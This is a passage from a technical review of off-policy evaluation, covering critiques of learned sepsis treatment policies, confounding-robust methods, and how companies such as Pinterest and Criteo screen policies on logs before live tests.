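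This happens because only patients who received no drugs count toward the estimate, and most of them were never very ill. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly affects the AI Clinician's score if that policy would have chosen different treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that a disagreement removes patients whether they survived or died. They added that a program biased toward healthy patients would mostly recommend no drugs, while theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

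The first point is correct in principle, because with complete states, correct probabilities and enough patients, the weights of the remaining patients would make up for those removed. With only a few short stays, the weights can't be relied on to do so. The second point is weaker, because it concerns what the policy recommends rather than which patients determine its estimated value. A policy that often recommends vasopressors can still match mainly short, uncomplicated stays.

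Komorowski and colleagues also offered evidence that doesn't use importance weights. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew in either direction. But Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no drugs. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge in their reply that the curve uses each patient's average difference. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

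### How patient groups and time steps shape the advice

Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the policy depends on the clustering. They divided the patients' measurements into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of recommendations. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Two hospitals could therefore apply the same method to the same data and get different advice for most patients.

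In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defend their model with a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This is a useful check, but a model can match the average result of the policy that generated its data and still be wrong about the actions that policy seldom took.

Jeter and colleagues object to the four-hour steps mainly because vasopressors work almost immediately. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within a single step, so the average for that step may look normal. A program could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise with the available data.

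Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version with one-hour steps on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, 40% of whom died. The best policy's estimated value implied a death rate of about 30%. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment during much of a period of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this test used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked example. They are right that it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician's own advice, but it does show that a policy with a high estimated value can still give advice that an intensive-care doctor would find alarming.

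Sun and Tang (2025) later compared time-step sizes more systematically in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays, 5.9% of which ended in death. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death.

Policies with a small effective sample size had estimated values close to 100, and the values fell as the effective sample size rose. Chance would produce this pattern. Twenty typical patients from this group have a 30% chance of all surviving, so a search over many policies will find some whose few matching patients all lived. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy. The minimum was 145 for their main group of policies, evaluated on four-hour data.

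They evaluated the chosen policies with every combination of training and test time step, using two versions of the learning method. Policies trained with one- or two-hour steps and a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour were the most stable. But the whole 95% interval was above the doctors' value of 94.09 in only three of the 32 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance if no policy were better. A four-hour policy tested on four-hour data had an estimated value of 94.9, but its interval, from 92.5 to 96.7, would not justify a switch with ζ = 0.

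### What doctors knew and the record omits

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the log, these patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died anyway. The program had almost no records of leaving them untreated, so it rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known poor results.

A larger log could correct that error but not hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the record influenced both the treatment and the outcome, as with the clerk in the earlier two-action example. A doctor may notice how a patient looks or hear something from the family, and not record it. No statistical test can establish that the record contains everything that mattered, so Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask clinicians whether it does.

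Decisions to stop treating dying patients are one known source of confounding. When doctors withdraw vasopressors because they expect a patient to die, a program may learn the withdrawal as a treatment. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. This rule misses patients whose care was withdrawn but who never received vasopressors. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this problem the "palliative confounder". It proposes artificially changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the policy responds as clinical guidelines require, because the usual measures of prediction error don't detect the problem.

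Another approach is to ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) does this for single decisions, using the same kind of limit, Λ, as Jin and colleagues' method. It finds the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline policy.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 30% of a group of patients whose records look alike. Survival was 80% among the treated patients and 75% among the others. Overall survival was 76.5%, so treating everyone appears to raise survival by 3.5 percentage points.

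With Λ = 2, a patient's true chance of treatment could be between 18% and 46%. The weight on a treated patient is one divided by this chance, so it could be between 2.2 and 5.7 instead of 3.3. In the worst case, the treated patients who died have the largest weight and those who survived have the smallest. Dividing by the total weight then gives an estimated survival rate of 60% if everyone is treated, 16 points below what doctors achieved. By this calculation, the apparent gain disappears once Λ reaches about 1.16.

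If the true strength of confounding is within the limit Λ, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. A cautious choice of Λ will often leave the baseline in place.

The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time, so Kallus and Zhou could learn policies from the observational records and evaluate them on the trial's patients. With realistic confounding, their method could improve on the baseline, while learning from the same records without protection against confounding did harm.

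Treating sepsis requires a series of decisions, which makes the worst case harder to calculate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lets the environment's transition probabilities differ from those in the log by up to a factor Λ at every step. In a sepsis simulator, its main estimator put a new policy's worst-case value at 0.53 with no difference allowed, 0.52 with Λ = 2 and 0.34 with Λ = 4. The simplest importance-weighted version gave 0.39, 0.53 and 0.29. The true worst-case value can't rise as Λ grows, so the increase from 0.39 to 0.53 must come from estimation error. Each figure is the median of only five runs.

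### A rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent policy decides only when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first one. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. At each hourly step, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin.

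The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The rule's estimated value was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment followed the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

This study is stronger than most because it has only two actions and four separate data sets. But the 31-point gain is difficult to interpret, because the reward combines death with short-term measurements. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that a death subtracts 20 points while each reduction in the norepinephrine dose adds one, so small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for a death. About 41% of the external patients died. If survival adds no points beyond avoiding that penalty, preventing every death would add only about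 eight points, and most of the estimated gain would have to come from the short-term measurements.

The lower odds of death avoid this problem but not confounding. The data lacked information on antibiotics, the source of the infection and whether doctors had controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, the strength a hidden cause would need in order to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (or its inverse if below 1), the formula is

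E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

Murray and colleagues give the result as 1.46, so a hidden cause that made both vasopressin treatment and the outcome 46% more likely could account for the entire apparent benefit. By the same formula, a hidden cause that made both about 27% more likely would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

Randomised trials also suggest a smaller benefit. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, 19% lower odds of death would reduce the death rate to about 35%. Murray and colleagues cite combined trial results that correspond to a death rate of about 38%, with an interval that includes the possibility of no benefit. Those trials mostly tested whether vasopressin and similar drugs help, not this rule for timing them, so the rule could still have a larger benefit.

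Researchers continue to produce such policies. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Conservative Q-Learning to choose steroid doses. They again used hospital records for both training and testing.

### Tests on doctors and patients

Nobody appears to have compared the estimated value of a learned sepsis policy with the outcomes of patients treated according to it. Testing the policy on a second hospital database doesn't provide this comparison, because doctors chose the treatments there too. If the same unrecorded factors influenced both treatment and outcome in the two databases, both estimates will have the same bias.

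The AI Clinician's creators planned to try it in British hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a news report from when the system was published. Published experiments have instead tested how doctors respond to advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical-care physicians' choices with quality ratings from experts. These experiments can measure whether doctors follow advice and whether experts approve of it, but not whether more patients survive.

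A randomised trial may soon test part of the vasopressin rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a study that randomly assigns 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to start vasopressin at a lower or higher threshold. Neither threshold comes from a learned policy. But the learned rule differs from current practice mainly by starting vasopressin earlier and in more patients, so finding no benefit from the lower threshold would be strong evidence against the rule.

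## Commercial systems that screen policies on logs before a live test

A website can show a new policy to 1% of its visitors for two weeks and withdraw it within minutes if something goes wrong, whereas trying an untested treatment policy on patients requires a clinical trial. The company can therefore use its logs to help choose which candidates to test live, without first having to prove from them that a candidate is better than the incumbent.

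### Facebook's notification policy

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, which Facebook used to train policies on its own logs. Horizon automatically runs six off-policy estimators during training, including importance weighting, a predictive model and several doubly robust combinations. Engineers use the estimates to compare models and settings, which would otherwise require many live tests. The first trained policy then serves a fraction of live traffic.

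On one real data set, the new policy's estimated total reward was 1.5 to 1.8 times the logged policy's. Such a large figure is doubtful because the program computed the estimates on records sampled from the training data, which the policy had already fitted. Three of the six estimators also treat each step as a separate decision, which biases them when episodes are long, as Gauci and colleagues acknowledge.

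One of the policies decides whether to send or drop each push notification. The reward counts people's later activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. The policy sends a notification when the estimated value of sending exceeds that of dropping by more than a threshold. A controller keeps adjusting the threshold so that the new policy sends about as often as the old one did. This prevents a large increase in notifications, but the new policy can still notify quite different people than the old one did.

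The policy trained on the log was safe enough to test live, but at first it did no better than the old one. It pulled ahead as it retrained daily on data from the people it was serving, with some random actions mixed in. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values for actions the old policy rarely took, which fresh data corrects. The cause isn't certain, because daily retraining might also have helped the old system and some benefits of a notification take days to appear.

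### Random traffic at Pinterest

Pinterest avoids much of the coverage problem by making some of its choices at random. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for its home feed, a page of recommended posts called Pins. For each request, an existing model predicts how the user will react to each of about 2,000 Pins, and a weighted sum of the predictions sets their order. The production policy uses the same weights for everyone, while the new policy chooses two of them for each request, one for saving a Pin and one for viewing related Pins. Each of these two weights has seven possible values, which gives 49 actions.

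On 1.25% of requests, the program picks one of the 49 uniformly at random. A network is trained on two weeks of these requests to predict both outcomes, and a separate week is used for testing. A candidate's score is the average outcome over the test requests where the random choice matched the candidate's choice. This is self-normalised importance weighting in which every weight is either 49 or 0. The production policy is scored on the same week of requests, and the estimated lift is the candidate's score minus the production policy's.

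Like the bank's random traffic in the earlier advertising study, this log can be used to screen any policy that chooses among the same actions. The action probabilities are known exactly, and no hidden information about the user could have influenced the choice. A log from the production policy alone would contain no evidence about other weights.

Random choice requires a lot of data because only one request in 49 counts toward a given policy's score. If users save something in 10% of requests, a million random requests yield about 20,000 matches, and the standard error is about 2% of the save rate. That is larger than many of the lifts Pinterest was looking for. A hundred million requests reduce the error to 0.2%. The method is practical only because each request is a single decision. Over a long series of decisions, complete matches would almost never occur.

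### Where Pinterest's estimates and live results disagree

A setting called α determines how much the policy favours related-Pin views over saves. Zhou and colleagues scored 25 values of α on the log and discarded any that another value beat on both measures. They chose three of the rest for a two-week live test, giving each 1% of traffic. In a second test, α depended on the type of user. "Core" users had saved something on at least four of the last 28 days, and "casual" users had merely been active on that many.

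| Users | α | Saves, from the log | Saves, live | Related-Pin views, from the log | Related-Pin views, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| All | 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| All | 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |
| Casual | 0.07 | +10.34% | +7.62% | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Casual | 0.14 | +5.04% | +3.36% | +2.53% | +0.58% |
| Casual | 0.18 | +2.36% | +1.90% | +3.26% | +1.02% |
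| Others | 0.17 | +4.87% | +1.70% | +0.50% | +0.13% |
| Others | 0.31 | +3.12% | −1.42% | +2.23% | +0.55% |
| Others | 0.35 | +0.70% | −2.44% | +3.23% | +0.73% |
| Core (three groups) | 0.28 | +0.02% | −0.09%, +0.36%, −0.11% | +0.75% | −0.30%, −0.20%, −0.33% |

The log-based estimate has the same sign as the live test result in 16 of 24 comparisons. Where both show an increase in related-Pin views, the log-based estimate is three to five times too high.

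Chance may explain some of the disagreements, but not all of them. Core users got the same α in all three versions of the second test, so the spread of their three results gives a rough measure of the noise. For related-Pin views, all three results lie between −0.20% and −0.33%, while the change predicted from the log was +0.75%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the log reliably predicts live results, mainly because the correlations between estimated and live lifts were mostly above 0.92. Each correlation is calculated from only three policies that differ in one setting, and is unaffected by any error that all three estimates share. Such an error doesn't change how the candidates rank, but it can affect whether any of them appears to beat the incumbent. For the "others" group, the correlation for saves was 0.929, although two of the three policies that looked better on the log reduced saves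 in the live test.

One possible source of a shared error is the production policy's score. Its weights, 91.6 and 9.1, are not among seven evenly spaced values from 10 to 200 and from 1 to 30, respectively. Scoring that policy by exact matches therefore requires a substitute, such as the nearest logged pair, and any error in the substitute shifts every estimated lift by the same amount. The log estimate also covers one request at a time and counts at most one save per request, whereas the live test measures people's behaviour over two weeks, during which earlier recommendations can affect what they do later.

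The screening still found a useful policy. With α = 0.24 for everyone, both measures rose in the live test, and the number of sessions with at least one key positive action rose by 0.13%. In another live comparison, giving everyone the new policy's average weights reduced saves by 0.24%, while the personalised policy raised them by 0.12%.

The mistakes also did little harm, because a policy that cuts saves by 2.44% in one group reduces that group's total saves by only about 0.02% while it runs on 1% of traffic. Pinterest can change α or restore the old weights through a configuration setting, and the system falls back on the old weights if the new policy responds too slowly.

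### Thirty-nine live tests at Criteo

The 2015 advertising experiments did not establish whether gains predicted from a log appear in practice. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues examined this in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), using 39 live tests at Criteo, an advertising company, that covered a few hundred billion recommendations.

Each action was a ranked list of products, so there were far more possible actions than at Pinterest, and the importance weights varied enormously. Uncapped estimates were too noisy to show which policy was better. Capping the weights, as Thomas and colleagues' clipped bound does with weighted returns, reduces noise but adds bias. In one test, a cap below about 100 kept the noise low enough to detect a 1% change, but guaranteeing an equally small bias required a cap above 10²³.

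Gilotte and colleagues therefore set the cap at 100 and compared four ways of estimating what it removes. The simplest counts the missing part as zero. The others assume the missing part would have performed like the rest, whether over the whole log, within groups of requests with similar expected rewards, or for each request separately.

| Treatment of the missing part | Correlation with live lift | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
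|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Fill in over the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Fill in by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Fill in by request | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

An example from the paper shows why filling in over the whole log can reverse a decision. Registered customers are 10% of visitors and are worth 10 each under the incumbent, while everyone else is worth 1, for an average of 1.9. The candidate raises the value of registered customers to 12, so its true average is 2.1. But it treats them very differently from the incumbent, so the cap removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The estimate is then

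(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8

and the better policy appears to be worse. Filling in separately for registered customers and everyone else gives the correct 2.1. Gilotte and colleagues found several live tests with this pattern.

Even with the best of the four methods, 44% of the predicted improvements weren't real. Gilotte and colleagues consider this tolerable because the harm from a bad policy ends with the live test, whereas a good policy rejected by the screen is never tested. The safety condition instead puts avoiding bad policies ahead of finding good ones. A deliberately low estimate suits a final decision, but screening with one at Criteo would have rejected nearly two thirds of the real improvements before a live test.

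How lenient the screen should be depends partly on how many live tests a company can run. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which describes a procedure for choosing minimum prices in an online marketplace, stresses what a company loses by wasting them. The analyst first replays each candidate on past data, then checks the effective sample size and whether a few extreme weights dominate the estimate. A candidate that passes these checks is ready for a live test but not yet for launch.

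### Newer comparisons

The most recent comparison is Netflix's *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), which estimates from logs how much viewers' engagement would fall if particular rows of titles were removed from the home page. Netflix removed rows in 11 live tests and measured the loss. The R² between the estimates and the live results was 0.82 (a correlation of about 0.91).

This is much better than Criteo's 0.49, but the task was easier. Removing titles that people watch will usually reduce engagement, so the researchers mainly had to estimate by how much. They chose a self-normalised estimator after trying several. If they used the same 11 tests to choose it, the agreement will look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

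*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between the results of 30 search-ranking experiments at Airbnb and those of later A/B tests. The method uses live searches rather than old logs, and works out what the other ranking would have shown for the same search. It failed mainly when the rankings relied on real-time information about the user. Both rankings then use the same user history, although each would have led to a different history if it had run alone.

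When two policies are scored on the same log, their errors partly cancel in the comparison, a benefit these correlations don't measure. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) finds that comparing policies on one log can identify the better one more often than an A/B test, even though each estimate is less accurate. Suppose each group in an A/B test has a standard error of 1, so the difference has a standard error of 1.41. If the two log estimates each have a standard error of 1.5 but their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.67. This doesn't help with errors like Pinterest's, where bias was a bigger problem than noise.

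Some companies screen policies before a live test without estimating their value. *AutoLR* (2026) combines offline measures related to clicks and watch time into one score, and rejects any change that worsens a protected measure by more than an allowed amount. The final decision depends on other outcomes measured in live tests, such as total time spent. New versions of a conversational AI system have no log of their own, so *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) runs them on a fixed set of tasks and checks whether the scores agree with later live results.

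### Using old tests and designing better logs

A completed A/B test is a log of actions chosen at random with known probabilities. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use such logs to decide whether a company should deploy an adaptive policy, which keeps changing its choices as results arrive. They compute doubly robust estimates for several adaptive policies and for simple fixed ones.

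On 2.5 million records from Criteo, the adaptive policies had clearly higher estimated values, so they are worth trying under this method. They had no clear advantage on 64,000 records from an email campaign or on the 614 records in the LaLonde data set. In one simulation, the treatment helps one type of customer, makes no difference to a second and harms a third. The adaptive policies succeeded about 70% of the time in this simulation, compared with 47% for giving everyone the same treatment.

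But the fixed policies in these comparisons ignore the customer's characteristics. The gains therefore show that personalising is worthwhile, but a fixed personalised rule might do as well as the adaptive policies. The estimates also describe each adaptive policy only as it stands after training, not as it changes later. Alves and colleagues checked the estimates only in a simulator with the same success rates as the original data, which they describe as a best case.

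A company can also plan the next log with future evaluations in mind. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which action probabilities make importance-weighted estimates most accurate. If the company knows neither the candidate policy nor how well the actions work, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. If it knows both, and the outcome is either success or failure, the best probability for each action is proportional to

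candidate's probability × √(success rate)

Suppose the candidate picks two actions equally often, with success rates of 4% and 16%. The formula gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The variance of the estimate is then 11% lower than if the company collected data by running the candidate, and 12% of visitors respond during collection instead of 10%.

The savings in data are largest when there are many possible actions. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, the candidate policy chose with equal probability among the ten best actions for each person. When the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random, only about one record in 1,000 contained one of those ten. When they were chosen from the ten actions with the highest rough estimates, 1,000 records gave the same accuracy as 100,000 uniform ones.

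However, such a log contains nothing about good actions that the rough estimates missed. As a compromise, Douglas and colleagues suggest that the company favour actions that seem good but keep some probability on the rest. Choosing actions uniformly at random makes more sense at Pinterest, which has only 49 actions and wants to compare many policies on one log.

### Replaying inventory policies on past demand

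For some decisions, a log can show exactly what a different policy would have cost. Suppose a shop restocks every morning, pays 1 for each unit left over and loses 10 for each unit it can't supply. Customers want 8, 14 and 6 units on three days. Stocking 10 units a day costs 2 + 40 + 4 = 46, and stocking 12 costs 4 + 20 + 6 = 30. The shop can calculate the second figure without ever having stocked 12 units, because its order doesn't affect demand.

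Replay of this kind needs no importance weights and has no coverage gaps. Every day of data can be used in full to evaluate every candidate, and all candidates face the same demand, which cancels much of the noise when comparing them. The battery owner in Petrik and colleagues' experiment was in a similar position because the owner's trades didn't affect the price. Replay is much less reliable for notifications or recommendations, where the action influences what the user does next.

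Replaying logs can also fail for inventory if the shop records sales instead of demand. Suppose the shop stocked 10 units a day and recorded sales of 8, 10 and 6. On those figures, stocking 10 units has a cost of 6 and stocking 12 has a cost of 12, so stocking 10 looks better even though it is the worse policy. Customers who find the shelf empty may also stop coming, which changes later demand.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, use replay to test inventory policies that a language model writes as short programs. The model reads the past demand, writes a policy, sees what it would have cost and tries again. A new policy becomes the current best only if it passes two tests:

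- the lower bound on its saving over a chosen reference policy is at least ξ
- the lower bound on its saving over the current best is at least ξ + ε

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth making, and ξ allows for differences between past and future demand. If no policy passes the first test, the company uses the reference policy.

The basic lower bound is the average saving minus a margin of B√(2 ln(2N/δ)/m), where m is the number of replayed demand sequences, B is the largest possible saving or loss in one of them, and N is the maximum number of comparisons. With 60 rounds and six starting policies, N is 125. With δ = 0.05, reducing the margin to a tenth of B takes about 1,700 sequences. Each experiment had only 100 days of past demand, so Huang and colleagues used a margin adjusted for short histories.

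The guarantee also assumes that the bounds remain valid while the model adapts its policies to earlier results. Simulating fresh demand for each comparison would ensure this. The bounds may fail if every comparison replays the same 100 days, because the model can gradually fit its policies to chance patterns in those days.

The chosen policies nevertheless did well on later demand. For each of 30 simulated products, Huang and colleagues compared the chosen policy with five standard ones over the following 30 days. It cost less than the best of the five for 25 products, with an average saving of 15.9% on those products. The same language model without the special training did so for 13. On real retail data, the trained model won 67% of the time.

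The figure of 25 out of 30 may be somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, and a later version succeeded for only 67% of the same products. The losses don't necessarily violate the guarantee, because it compares the new policy with one reference policy chosen beforehand, not with whichever of the five turns out best.
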